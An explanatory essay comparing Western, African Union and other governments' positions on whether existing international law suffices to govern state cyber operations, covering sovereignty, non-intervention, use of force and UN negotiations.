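# Western governments' case that existing international law is sufficient for cyberspace

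## The rules at issue and the documents that interpret them

States use computer networks to spy on one another, meddle in foreign elections and disrupt banks, power companies and government offices. No worldwide treaty sets rules specifically for these cyber operations, and much of the international law that might govern them is older than the internet. The United Nations Charter dates from 1945, and the court judgments that lawyers cite most often in this field arose from disputes over naval mines and support for rebels. Since 2012 the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands and Germany have each published a national position, which is a government's statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations. All five say that the law already in force applies and that the remaining work is to interpret it.

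The claim that existing international law applies to cyber operations is different from the claim that it is sufficient, meaning that states need no new binding rules. Governments often assert the first, and readers take them to mean the second. Koh (2012), in *International Law in Cyberspace*, speaking as the US State Department's legal adviser, denied that cyberspace is a "law-free" zone. He was claiming only that the law applies, and he left for later the question "whether and what additional understandings are needed". His successor, Egan (2016), said in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* that many states, including the United States, generally believe the existing framework is sufficient. *Applicability of international law*, from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, presents passages from other governments' statements. Austria wrote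 in 2024 that the law applies in its entirety and, separately, that it sees no need for a new binding instrument "for the time being". Denmark affirmed in 2023 that the law applies, then explained why its interpretation remains unclear.

### The general rules

International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Most of the rules below are wholly or partly customary, so governments' public statements are important evidence of what states believe the law to be.

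If malicious code cuts off a country's electricity, another state has broken international law only if the act is legally that state's own and breaches an obligation it owed. In law, attribution means treating an act as the act of a state. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army or intelligence service, and of bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law. It is also responsible for the conduct of private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. People also use "attribution" to mean finding out who carried out an operation. Egan distinguished both meanings from the political decision to name a culprit in public.

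The most serious obligation is in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Force on a state's territory with that state's consent does not break the rule. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, advised in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon. An armed attack triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for armed rebels, the court reserved the term "armed attack" for "the most grave forms" of force. Global Partners Digital (2020), an organisation that works on digital policy, likewise describes an armed attack as a use of force that crosses a certain threshold of severity. On this reading, a state has no right to respond with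 force to an unlawful use of force below that threshold.

Most hostile cyber operations do far less damage than a bomb, so the governments' case relies heavily on rules that apply below the threshold of force. One of these, the rule of non-intervention, bans states from coercing another state in matters it has the right to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice described coercion as the "very essence" of a prohibited intervention. Public criticism of another government does not break the rule.

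Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own borders and its independence from other states. All sides in this debate accept that states have sovereignty, but they disagree about whether it is also a rule, meaning that a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it infringes another state's territorial sovereignty, even without force or coercion. The legality of quietly entering a foreign ministry's servers and changing nothing, for example, depends on this question.

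The malicious code in the example may have passed through servers in a third country, which raises the question of due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. The authority usually cited for this duty is the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. Because the duty concerns what a state knew and failed to do, a breach can be established without proving that the state ran the operation itself.

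A victim state can always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. It can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, intended to make another state stop its own unlawful act. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must end when the other state returns to compliance.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies only once an armed conflict exists, and it binds all sides regardless of who started the fighting. Its principle of distinction permits attacks only on military objectives. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

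### Expert manuals and UN reports

Independent experts worked out in detail how international law applies to cyberspace before most governments did. International lawyers invited by the CCDCOE wrote the first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, on cyber warfare, and the second, published in 2017, which also covers peacetime operations. The manuals do not represent the views of NATO or any state, although the Dutch and German governments draw on the second.

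Governments meanwhile negotiated at the United Nations, at first in Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small groups that adopt reports by consensus. The 2013 group, with experts from 15 states, was the first to accept explicitly that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information and communications technology (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*).

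In 2015, a UN group of 20 experts followed with a list of principles: sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on force, respect for human rights and non-intervention. It also noted the humanitarian law principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. The group recommended 11 voluntary, non-binding norms of conduct as well. Under one of them, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. This norm introduced due diligence into the UN texts as an expectation, whatever its status in general international law.

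Western lawyers have since described the 2015 report as slightly more explicit than it is. Egan said that it recognised the right of self-defence, but the report refers only to the "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" and does not use the word self-defence. Michael Schmitt, an editor of the Tallinn Manuals, argued in Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) that the phrase can only mean self-defence, because the Charter uses "inherent right" only in Article 51. His reading is persuasive, but the delegations chose not to use the word.

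Such ambiguity was no longer enough for the 2016–2017 group, whose members could not agree on naming self-defence and international humanitarian law in their report, or on a right to respond to wrongful acts. They produced no report. Cuba, which objected along with Russia and China, argued that a reference to humanitarian law "would legitimize a scenario of war" in cyberspace. Schmitt replies that a law restraining conduct in war does not authorise anyone to start one.

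In March 2021 the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which the General Assembly had set up on Russia's initiative and opened to all UN members, reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. Its report has less legal detail than the expert groups' reports but has the consensus of all UN members. In May a new GGE of 25 states became the first GGE to name international humanitarian law, and noted that it applies only in armed conflict. The group did not settle the status of sovereignty and due diligence or mention countermeasures by name.

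The UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) followed in July, with national views from 15 of the 25 states in the group. Contributors included the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands, as well as Russia, Brazil and Kenya. China and France were also in the group but did not contribute. A second OEWG discussed new binding rules, among many other subjects, from 2021 to 2025.

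### The national positions and the African text

Koh opened the series on 18 September 2012, at a legal conference of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, in Fort Meade, Maryland. He gave ten short answers on what the law requires, then raised three questions that he declined to settle, on novel kinds of force, infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share, and attribution. He said the United States had already submitted most of the ten answers to the UN experts. Egan spoke at Berkeley's law school on 10 November 2016 and spent much of his speech urging other governments to publish their views. He complained that states rarely did so, which left each guessing what the others thought lawful and risked miscalculation in a crisis. Other states soon began to publish their views, and Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, suggests that they may have been responding to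 Egan's appeal and a similar call from the 2015 GGE.

The British positions come mainly from speeches by attorneys general, the government's chief legal advisers, at Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London. Wright (2018) was the first UK minister to put the country's view on record, in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, delivered that May. The UK added a written statement for the GGE in June 2021. Braverman's *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022), delivered in May 2022, took the fundamentals as given and concentrated on peacetime, above all on non-intervention.

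During a parliamentary debate on Russian espionage in December 2018, the Dutch government promised to explain how existing law applies to the digital domain. Foreign minister Stef Blok did so on 5 July 2019, also on behalf of the ministers of defence, of justice and security, and of the interior, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019). The covering letter is mostly about diplomacy, and the legal analysis is in an appendix. The appendix's English translation, the Government of the Netherlands' *International law in cyberspace*, carries a warning that only the Dutch text is authoritative. France's Ministry of the Armed Forces published its own paper, *International Law Applied to Operations in Cyberspace*, in September 2019.

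Germany followed on 5 March 2021 with *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. The foreign and defence ministries prepared it in cooperation with the interior ministry. They warned readers not to draw conclusions from anything the paper omits, and added that a reference to the Tallinn Manual does not necessarily mean that Germany endorses the cited passage.

The African Union's Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted the Common African Position on 29 January 2024. *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, published on EJIL: Talk! by the rapporteur who drafted the position, describes the process. His first draft went to the union's Commission on International Law in May 2023. Over 200 African diplomats, experts and government lawyers attended a Canadian-funded training programme where editors of the Tallinn Manual taught. African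 jurists also took part, to question what the trainers said. Government experts then negotiated the wording in Tunisia, with German and British funding, and finished the last disputed paragraphs on 9 January 2024. All 55 member states could take part in the working group, though only some sit on the council.

### How much legal weight they carry

None of these documents is a treaty, and none can bind another state. But according to UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, a national position can serve as evidence of *opinio juris* or of a state's practice, and can help show how existing treaties and customs apply to cyberspace. If enough states adopt the same view, it can contribute to a new customary rule.

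A speech can be as good evidence of a government's view as a written paper if the speaker has authority to state that view and states it firmly. Wright called his statement on sovereignty the "UK Government's position", so other states can hold the United Kingdom to it. Egan said that US government lawyers were still studying when an operation violates sovereignty, which commits the United States to little. Ministry papers are drafted more carefully, but it also matters who signed them. Four ministers back the Dutch paper, and three ministries back the German one. The French paper names only the armed forces ministry, although UNIDIR and CCDCOE both treat it as France's position.

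The African Union's common position represents 55 governments, whereas by early 2024 only 29 states had published individual positions, more than half of them members of the UN's Western European and Others group. The rapporteur helped write the common position, but he is surely right to call it "a rich source of evidence of opinio juris". Custom also requires state practice, however, and he concedes that African states are neither the main targets of hostile cyber operations nor among the leading operators. Western governments have more practice but keep most of it secret, which means that much of their legal argument also rests on their published statements. The common position records what the African governments could agree on and may hide where they differ. The African Union has asked its members to consider publishing national positions as well.

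## Why these governments say existing law is enough, and the case for new rules

Visek recounts that in 1998 Russia proposed a UN resolution that described cyber capabilities as a new "information weapon" and called for a new legal regime. Western governments have been answering versions of that proposal ever since. Some of their arguments are about what the law already covers, while others are about the harm governments would do by admitting that it has gaps. The arguments about harm would hold even if the gaps were real.

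### The arguments for relying on existing law

Koh argued that law made for one technology can govern the next. He said that international humanitarian law "affirmatively anticipates technological innovation". The practice of reviewing new weapons is an example. American lawyers first ask whether the law of war forbids a weapon altogether, then review each operation that uses it. Koh said states should review cyber capabilities too. The ban on force is also easy to apply to cyber operations when the results are physical. If malicious code opens a dam above a town, the flood is a use of force, just as it would be if a bomb had broken the dam.

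Koh admitted that some cyber operations have no clear physical parallel and raise "profound questions about exactly what we mean by 'force'". He replied that conventional force raises similar uncertainty. The United States and other governments have long disagreed about how grave a use of force must be before it triggers the right of self-defence, so a hard cyber case does not show that cyberspace needs its own legal framework. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every legal dispute as proof of a gap, but a weaker one to a government that wants a treaty to settle the old disagreements too. Koh also conceded that existing precedents give no clear answer to many of the new questions.

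Braverman relied on customary law for peacetime, when most state cyber operations take place. Customary law "is not static", she said, because it develops with what states do and say and can adapt to new technology. When a new kind of operation appears, governments can say whether they think it unlawful, and if enough of them agree, the scope of a rule becomes clearer without a treaty conference. But this takes time, and Braverman said that the limits of coercion, the central element of non-intervention, were not yet settled. She also insisted that a prohibition must be clearly established before it binds anyone. Until custom develops, a state can therefore do something harmful and plausibly maintain that no rule forbids it.

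Wright argued on tactical grounds that governments should not concede that international law is too hard to apply to cyberspace, because states that resent legal limits "will seize on any excuse" to call it outdated. The German government has used similar reasoning against a treaty. In answers to a parliamentary inquiry, translated by Sinha and Talmon (2024) in *Germany's Position on an 'International Network Law'*, it said a comprehensive treaty "would give the impression that cyberspace is unregulated". This concern is a reason to describe gaps in the law carefully, but it does not show that the law has no gaps. A treaty also need not create this impression. The German government counts the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, as part of the law of cyberspace, and that treaty has hardly persuaded states that everything outside it is permitted.

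Egan argued that clear legal standards promote stability. They reduce the risk of miscalculation, he said, and give states that obey them a stronger basis for criticising those that do not and for rallying others to respond. Several governments have since tried to make the published views easier to compare. The *German Statement at the March 2022 OEWG Agenda Item 5e* (2022) backed an American idea for a database of national positions and asked for a table showing where they agree and differ.

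Egan also relied on voluntary norms to supplement the law. In 2016 the United States was promoting four: states should not steal trade secrets to help their own companies, damage critical infrastructure or obstruct the teams that respond to computer emergencies, and they should help one another investigate cybercrime. Egan said such norms could become customary law if states came to treat them as legally required. Norms have the advantage of letting governments agree on conduct before they agree on law. But a supplement is most useful where the law has gaps or is unclear, so the American interest in norms is somewhat at odds with a strong claim that the law is sufficient.

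### How far each government goes

Of the American and British officials, only Egan called the law itself sufficient. Wright asked "whether our current understanding is sufficient". His question leaves open whether the law is sufficient, because a government can believe that the law is complete but its own understanding of it is not.

France's 2019 paper does not state that existing law is enough either. Its English text, published as the French Ministry of Defense's *National position of France (2019)*, says that states have to obey international law before suitable regulation of cyberspace can develop, and that such regulation "must become a priority". This asserts that the law applies and implies that suitable regulation is still to come, without specifying whether it should be binding. The closest Dutch statement in Visek's footnotes is that the boundaries of what is permissible "have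 yet to fully crystallise", which is also a cautious claim about how existing law applies.

Delegates went further at the UN. Gronke and Steinbrecher list the Netherlands and the European Union, which spoke for 35 states, among those that stressed in the 2021–2025 OEWG that existing law is sufficient. As EU members, France and Germany are therefore associated with the claim, even though the passages from their own papers do not make it. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom also said that existing rules can accommodate the distinctive features of cyberspace. The United States and France made the narrower claim that talk of gaps or additional rules is premature, which allows for such talk later.

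Germany's statements show most clearly why the two claims need separating. In a 2021 paper and in comments on a UN draft, the German government said that existing law applies. The paper says that international law "as it stands provides binding guidance" and applies "without reservation". In the comments, Germany similarly called existing law a binding framework that voluntary norms complement.

In the answers that Sinha and Talmon translate, Germany makes the firmer claim that existing treaties need no comprehensive, systematic adaptation, because the ordinary methods of treaty interpretation can generally settle how they apply. But Germany also accepts that there is room for new binding instruments on particular subjects, including cybercrime and artificial intelligence. This position is easier to defend than the claim that no new law is needed, and it fits what Western governments do,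 since many of them have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

### The case for a treaty

Russia, China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan have argued most consistently for a new binding instrument. Russia submitted an outline of a convention on "international information security" to the OEWG, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors, and Iran, Cuba and China supported it. Among states with less at stake in the rivalry between Russia and the West, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka have also argued for binding rules, and Vietnam and Burkina Faso have expressed support for them.

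These governments do not reject existing law entirely. Russia told the last expert group that states had reached consensus on the applicability of "universally accepted principles and norms", and Visek lists Pakistan's 2023 position among those recognising that the principles of humanitarian law apply to cyber operations in armed conflict. But in the OEWG, all five disputed that existing law applies automatically.

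Supporters of new rules first argue that cyberspace has unique technical characteristics that rules made for other settings do not address. Canada and Switzerland replied that cyberspace is not unique enough to need a different approach. The German government's reply is better because it accepts that cyberspace has special features, namely close cross-border interdependence, the immateriality of cyber processes and anonymity. It says that lawyers should interpret existing rules in light of these features. On this view, digitalisation is a social fact that creates new cases for the law but cannot change the law by itself.

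Second, the treaty's supporters say existing law leaves gaps that only a binding instrument can fill. Canada, Mexico and the European Union answered that the gaps are in states' understanding of the law, not in the law itself. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, Visek asked whether encrypting another state's data, with no other effect, would be unlawful, and left the question for states to consider. Until they agree on an answer, telling a victim that the law is complete does little to help.

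However, a treaty would also require the agreement that states lack. In the OEWG's final session, Brazil, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Finland wanted the report to describe when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. Russia and Israel resisted because states' views diverged. Russia was unwilling to have an existing rule spelled out in a non-binding report while it was asking for new binding rules. Its caution may have been reasonable, but the drafters of a treaty would face the same disagreement.

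Accountability is the third reason. Russia and Iran argue that only a universal treaty can hold states responsible for unlawful cyber operations, and that accusations without technical evidence are political. Cuba and Nicaragua have proposed a multilateral body to decide who is responsible. Western governments reply that the customary law of state responsibility already covers this, and Visek added that Russia and Iran are among the states most often accused. That may explain their motive without answering their argument. Egan had said that under existing law a victim state "acts as its own judge of the facts" and need not publish its evidence. A state with large intelligence services can use that freedom far more easily than a small state, which has to rely on its allies' word. An international body could reduce this inequality, provided the suspected states cooperated.

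Inequality also weakens the argument from custom. If the law develops with what states do and say, the states that do and say the most influence it most. The rapporteur who drafted the African common position wrote on EJIL: Talk! that most national positions are Western because other governments often have far fewer lawyers and technical experts to work on them. Koh's speech gives critics another reason for suspicion, because he said that wide acceptance of the established rules would help the United States in "pushing back against those who would seek to introduce brand new rules" that might harm American interests.

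But Koh said this while urging American officials to obey those rules, and a rule that benefits a state can also be good law. Western governments have also paid for legal training elsewhere, including part of the African process. This training helps other states take part in interpretation, but it doesn't settle whether interpretation is enough. Negotiating a treaty would not remove the advantage of powerful states either, because they also bring more lawyers to treaty conferences.

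### The African Union and the states in between

Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt have declined to side with either camp. They told the OEWG that applying existing law and negotiating new rules are compatible, because work on the first may show where the second is needed. They accept that existing law applies to cyberspace. Brazil joined Germany and the Netherlands in submitting papers on how humanitarian law governs cyber operations, and Egypt joined the same two governments in proposing text on points of legal agreement for the final report. The three leave open whether existing law is sufficient. Logically, this is the easiest position to defend, since nobody can know whether the law is enough before working out what it requires. But it doesn't settle when states should move from interpreting existing law to drafting new rules.

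The African Union's common position (2024) also begins by affirming that international law applies, but it describes the remaining work more broadly than the Western governments do. It refers both to clarifying how the law applies and, "where necessary", to developing its rules further (paragraph 6). It adds that all states have an equal right to take part and that their views carry equal weight. It favours a UN declaration on the subject, negotiated with the participation of other organisations (paragraph 7). The African Union presents the position as a non-exhaustive contribution that may change with technology and further discussion (paragraph 10).

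A General Assembly declaration would differ from both main proposals, a treaty and a collection of national positions. It does not in itself bind states as a treaty does, but it can record what they accept as law. The common position itself cites the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations as one of the texts that reflect the ban on intervention. A declaration would also give governments without a position of their own a direct say in a single text, which a collection of national positions would not.

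The African Union does not say which rules need developing, but in paragraph 17 it warns against codifying any rule that would let states enforce their laws on foreign territory, or that would set a minimum level of harm before an intrusion violates sovereignty. Given the disparity in technical capabilities, it argues, such rules would in practice be "reserved for the most powerful States", a phrase from the *Corfu Channel* judgment. The African Union therefore shares the treaty camp's worry about power, but concludes that a badly negotiated text could take away protection that, on its reading of the law, weaker states already have.

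### The UN talks since 2021

Both camps had plenty of time to make their case in the OEWG. Russia spoke on international law 39 times and Iran 38, more than any other delegation, while the United Kingdom spoke 29 times and the United States 25. In 2023 Western governments joined the consensus on the group's second annual report, which noted that states might develop additional binding obligations in future, if appropriate. That sentence does not commit them to anything, but it is difficult to reconcile with a claim that existing law will always be enough.

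More states published their national views, as Egan had recommended. Twenty-three had done so when the group began its work in December 2021. Twelve more did so during its term, and Belgium and Slovenia followed after it ended. The European Union adopted a common declaration in 2024. UN members as a whole reached much less agreement on how to interpret the law. The group's final report of July 2025 relied largely on wording from earlier UN reports and the Charter, and its main addition on international law was a detailed list of training efforts and proposals. It mentioned humanitarian law only as a subject on which states had expressed views. The European Union, Brazil and Australia complained that the report left out much of the legal discussion, while Russia and Iran complained that it left out the proposals for a binding instrument.

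Visek, then acting legal adviser to the State Department, gave the fullest recent statement of the American view in a speech at Temple University in April 2024. The *Temple Law Review* printed it in its Fall 2024 issue. He said he did not intend to introduce new US views. He maintained that all of international law, both treaties and custom, applies in cyberspace, and that the question is how to interpret it. He presented Russia's call for a new regime as an argument that most states had moved past, but he did not repeat Egan's statement that the framework is sufficient. He cited the more than 30 states that had published their views as evidence of progress. Many of those states agree on the main principles, but Visek ended his discussion of each major rule with a list of open questions.

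American and British delegates took the same approach in 2025. At the OEWG's tenth session in February, the United States, under its new administration, joined the governments that wanted the final report to record progress on humanitarian law. At the last session in July, the United Kingdom was still asking for more detail on the use of force.

The group's successor is a permanent UN body called the Global Mechanism. Visek had supported a permanent forum for practical discussion of the existing framework, an idea that 161 states backed in the General Assembly in 2023. Governments disagreed about how the new body should address international law. The United States, France and Canada wanted international law to be part of all the discussions, while Russia and Iran wanted a separate group on it. A separate group would also have given Russia and Iran a regular place to press for a treaty.

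Both camps see a use for exercises in which officials apply the law to an invented cyber incident. China, Russia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among the sponsors of one such workshop, held by UNIDIR in November 2023. France, Germany and the United States value the exercises as a way to reach common interpretations, while Russia and Iran expect them to show that a binding instrument is needed. The exercises could provide some evidence on whether existing law is sufficient. The Western claim would be stronger if lawyers from rival governments kept reaching the same answer under existing rules, while repeated disagreement about the same facts would strengthen the case for new ones.

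## Which cyber operations each position treats as unlawful

The national positions are detailed enough to apply to a hypothetical case. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency breaks into a ministry's network and secretly copies its files. It later breaks into hospital computers and shuts them down for a day, then disables an air traffic control system, causing aircraft to crash. The two countries are at peace, the victim has not consented or broken the law itself, and nobody disputes who is responsible. The governments agree about the crash and largely agree about the hospitals. They disagree about the files, mainly because they disagree about sovereignty.

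### Sovereignty

The British government does not recognise a rule of sovereignty, separate from the ban on intervention, that a cyber operation could break. Wright accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system, but said that no specific ban on cyber activity follows from it. In its 2021 statement, printed in the UN General Assembly's compendium, the UK added that the general concept of sovereignty is not clear enough to establish such a ban. Braverman also wanted to protect legitimate activity that crosses borders "millions of times a second".

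The United States is less definite. Egan left open when a non-consensual operation violates sovereignty. He said that a remote operation on computers in another country is not unlawful per se, and that this is clearest when the operation has little or no effect there. Most states collect intelligence abroad, and he inferred from this practice that customary law contains no general ban on it. He added that "intelligence collection" has no fixed definition, so a particular operation could still break some rule.

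Egan had said that an operation could be unlawful even if it fell short of force. The 2021 American contribution to the UN General Assembly's compendium extends this to operations that also fall short of intervention. That leaves room for another rule, presumably sovereignty, but the American government did not say what such a rule would forbid.

Germany and the Netherlands both treat sovereignty as a rule. In the UN General Assembly's compendium, the Dutch government cites the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty. Japan's contribution points out that the court counted American flights over Nicaragua as a violation of sovereignty in addition to the unlawful intervention. This is good evidence that sovereignty is a separate rule from the ban on intervention. But hackers, unlike aircraft, need not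 physically enter another country, so the UK can still argue that the judgment does not settle the question for cyber operations.

Neither government applies the rule to every intrusion. The Dutch generally endorse the Tallinn Manual's test, which is based on infringement of territorial integrity and interference with inherently governmental functions, but they say the meaning of both is still debated. They also point out that cloud providers move data between countries, so investigators cannot always tell whether an operation has crossed a border. Dutch police face this problem because the evidence in a purely domestic case is often on a foreign server. Lawyers have traditionally regarded a cross-border investigation without permission as a violation of sovereignty, but the Dutch government reports that opinion is divided on what counts as a cross-border investigation online.

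Germany gives the most detailed threshold. In its view, an operation that causes physical effects and harm in another state violates that state's sovereignty. An operation that only stops software from working may also violate sovereignty if the impairment is substantial, and a violation becomes highly probable if the failure has substantial physical consequences. Negligible effects below "a certain impact threshold", which Germany does not specify, are not enough by themselves. Germany treats damage to critical infrastructure as a sign of a violation but not as proof, partly because states have no common definition of the term.

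France sets no such threshold. The French Ministry of Defense wrote that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems, or "any effects produced on French territory by digital means", breaches sovereignty. The gravity of the breach affects only how France responds. Just Security's 2019 assessment, *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber*, found it unclear which effects would qualify, including whether slowing a system down would be enough. Secretly copying data raises a similar doubt, because the system may keep working perfectly. However, when the ministry discusses wartime operations, it lists intelligence-gathering among the "virtual" effects of cyber weapons. On that usage, copying French government files would also be a breach.

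By contrast, paragraph 16 of the African Union's common position makes "any unauthorized access" by a state to computer infrastructure in another state unlawful, and expressly rejects a minimum threshold of harm. Since the rule covers only unauthorised access, it does not threaten the ordinary cross-border traffic that Braverman wanted to protect. Paragraph 15 also forbids a state from enforcing its law on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity from there, even if the enforcement causes no harm. This is much stricter than the Dutch account of police practice.

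The Opinio Juris blog post *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* calls this view "pure" sovereignty. On the rival "relative" view, an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it causes some kind of harm. The post names France, Iran and Switzerland as the only states that had taken the pure view before the African Union did, and places the United States, Germany and New Zealand on the relative side. That classification fits Germany well but makes the American position look firmer than it is, since Egan declined to specify when an intrusion violates sovereignty.

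The post describes a ban on cyber-espionage as the most important consequence of the pure view, but acknowledges that most scholars think international law does not regulate espionage. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) likewise interprets the African text as covering espionage that targets data on a state's servers, even if it does no harm. Paragraph 16 does not use the word espionage, but the interpretation is sound because hacking into a server and copying its files requires unauthorised access.

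### Non-intervention

All the governments accept the ban on intervention, and their usual example of a violation is interference in an election. Egan called the rule relatively narrow, but said manipulating another country's election results, or interfering with its ability to hold an election, would be a clear violation. Wright gave the same example and added interference in the fundamental operation of Parliament or in the stability of the financial system. Beyond these cases, the governments differ on what counts as coercion.

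In the UN General Assembly's compendium, the Netherlands defines coercion narrowly, as compelling a state to do, or not do, something against its will. The intervening state must be trying to change the victim's behaviour. Germany also requires an intention to intervene, and says that the victim's will must be "manifestly bent", but its examples are broad. They include inciting riots through online disinformation so that people cannot vote properly, and seriously eroding public trust in a state's political institutions.

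The hospital shutdown is a hard case for the Dutch definition. If the agency makes no demand and only wants to cause chaos, it is difficult to say what the agency has compelled the victim to do. Braverman addressed this problem with a wider test. Under her test, coercion can consist in depriving a state of "its freedom of control" over matters it is entitled to decide freely, even if nobody can identify a particular decision the operation forced or prevented.

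She illustrated the test with four sectors:

- **Energy:** cutting off power to homes, schools or banks, or stopping the national supply chain by damaging or blocking pipelines.
- **Medicine:** making hospital computers stop working, disrupting the dispatch of ambulances, or interrupting supplies of essential medicines and vaccines.
- **The economy:** disrupting the networks a state needs to set monetary policy or collect taxes, or the systems that support lending, saving and insurance.
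- **Elections:** changing the result by tampering with the count, or preventing a vote by making voter registration fail.

These examples make the British position much easier to apply, but governments must still judge each case. Braverman said that such operations "could" be unlawful and that their scale and effect matter. She also kept the word "coercively" in her general statements about each sector, so a government could accept her list and still deny that a brief shutdown at one hospital was coercive.

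Just Security predicted in 2019 that the UK would adopt a relatively low threshold for coercion to make up for rejecting a sovereignty rule. Braverman's test largely fits that prediction, since it covers much of the disruption that Germany and France would treat as a breach of sovereignty. It does not cover espionage, because she described routine information-gathering as legitimate and not coercive.

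The United States has moved somewhat in the same direction on health. In its contribution to the UN General Assembly's compendium, it says that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its population's health could be unlawful intervention, for example if the interference affected vaccine research or computer-controlled ventilators during a pandemic.

The African Union also views coercion broadly, but focuses on its purpose. It defines coercion as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State". In its view, the victim need not lose all freedom of choice, threats can be coercive, and a failed attempt is still unlawful. An unsuccessful attack on a hospital network would therefore count as intervention if it was intended to force a change of policy. The British position on such an attack is less clear, because Braverman stresses loss of control. The African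 Union says that the definition needs further study, and presumes that ordinary diplomacy is not coercive.

The French Ministry of Defense wrote that interference may be unlawful if it harms, or may harm, France's political, economic, social or cultural system. The ministry did not mention coercion, but Just Security presumed that France still requires it, because the wording draws so directly on the *Nicaragua* judgment.

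### Force and armed attack

Governments agree most closely about cyber operations that kill people or destroy things. Koh compared the physical damage from such operations with that of a bomb, and his examples included triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. He also listed the context, the target and the attacker's intent among the factors to consider. The UK, Germany and the Netherlands likewise compare an operation's effects with those of conventional force.

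The African Union makes the same comparison, but its examples go a little beyond physical destruction. They include permanently disabling critical infrastructure and deactivating a missile defence system.

The French Ministry of Defence wrote that an operation with no physical effects may also be a use of force, depending on factors such as its origin, how deeply it penetrates a system and the nature of the target. Its examples were penetrating military systems to weaken French defences, and financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks on France. The first could cause trouble in practice, because a foreign agency might regard an intrusion into a military network as ordinary reconnaissance while France saw it as an attempt to compromise its defences.

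The Dutch government is more tentative, saying in the UN General Assembly's compendium that it cannot rule out treating an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact as a use of force. Ank Bijleveld, then defence minister, went further in a speech that Just Security quoted, suggesting that a cyberattack on the entire Dutch financial system would be an armed attack. The Dutch legal text acknowledges that states have not agreed on whether an operation that causes no deaths or physical damage can be an armed attack. Her statement is therefore better evidence of what the Netherlands might claim than of what other governments accept.

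The old dispute about how grave force must be to justify self-defence extends to cyber operations. Koh said that the United States sees no threshold between an unlawful use of force and an armed attack, and the 2021 American text treats the two as a single category, "use of force / armed attack". France, Germany, the Netherlands and the African Union follow the International Court of Justice in reserving the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force.

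If malicious code destroyed the machinery in one factory but injured nobody, the victim could have a right to use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence under the American position. France might consider the damage too limited to count as an armed attack.

France's threshold is sometimes lower than Britain's, however. The French Ministry of Defense would treat an operation that caused considerable economic damage as an armed attack, and would add together smaller attacks from the same source. The British statement of 2021 lists the physical destruction of property, injury and death as relevant factors, but does not mention economic harm.

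Governments also disagree about who can commit an armed attack and when the right of self-defence begins. The United States and Germany accept that a non-state group can commit one. The African Union and France require that the attack be attributable to a state, though France makes an exception for groups that resemble states, such as Islamic State. The United States, the UK and France allow self-defence against an imminent attack. Australia's contribution to the UN General Assembly's compendium justifies this on the grounds that a devastating cyberattack might begin "in a split-second", leaving the victim no later chance to defend itself. The African Union calls the question controversial and favours a restrictive reading of the exceptions to the ban on force.

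In wartime, "attack" has another meaning, and the rules that protect civilians from attack depend on it. The French Ministry of Defense counts a cyber operation as an attack if the targeted system can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and the enemy has to act to restore it, for instance by reinstalling a network. Australia's test, in the UN General Assembly's compendium, is narrower because it requires foreseeable death, injury, or damage to or destruction of objects. The UK asks whether the effects are the same as or similar to those of a physical attack. Wiping the software from a civilian company's computers would therefore be an attack for France, but might not be one for Australia. Germany's position is close to France's, since it does not require physical damage. Neither country regards merely copying data as an attack.

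### The three operations compared

The table applies the peacetime rules to the invented case. "Stated" means the government has named this kind of operation or set out a rule that clearly covers it. "Inferred" means the verdict comes from applying a more general test.

| Government | Copying the ministry's files | Shutting down hospital computers for a day | Disabling air traffic control, with crashes |
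|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not unlawful in itself (stated) | Possibly intervention (inferred) | Use of force and armed attack (stated) |
| United Kingdom | No breach (inferred) | Intervention, depending on the facts (stated) | Unlawful (stated); use of force and probably armed attack (inferred) |
| France | Breach of sovereignty (inferred) | Breach of sovereignty (stated) | Use of force; armed attack if many people die (inferred) |
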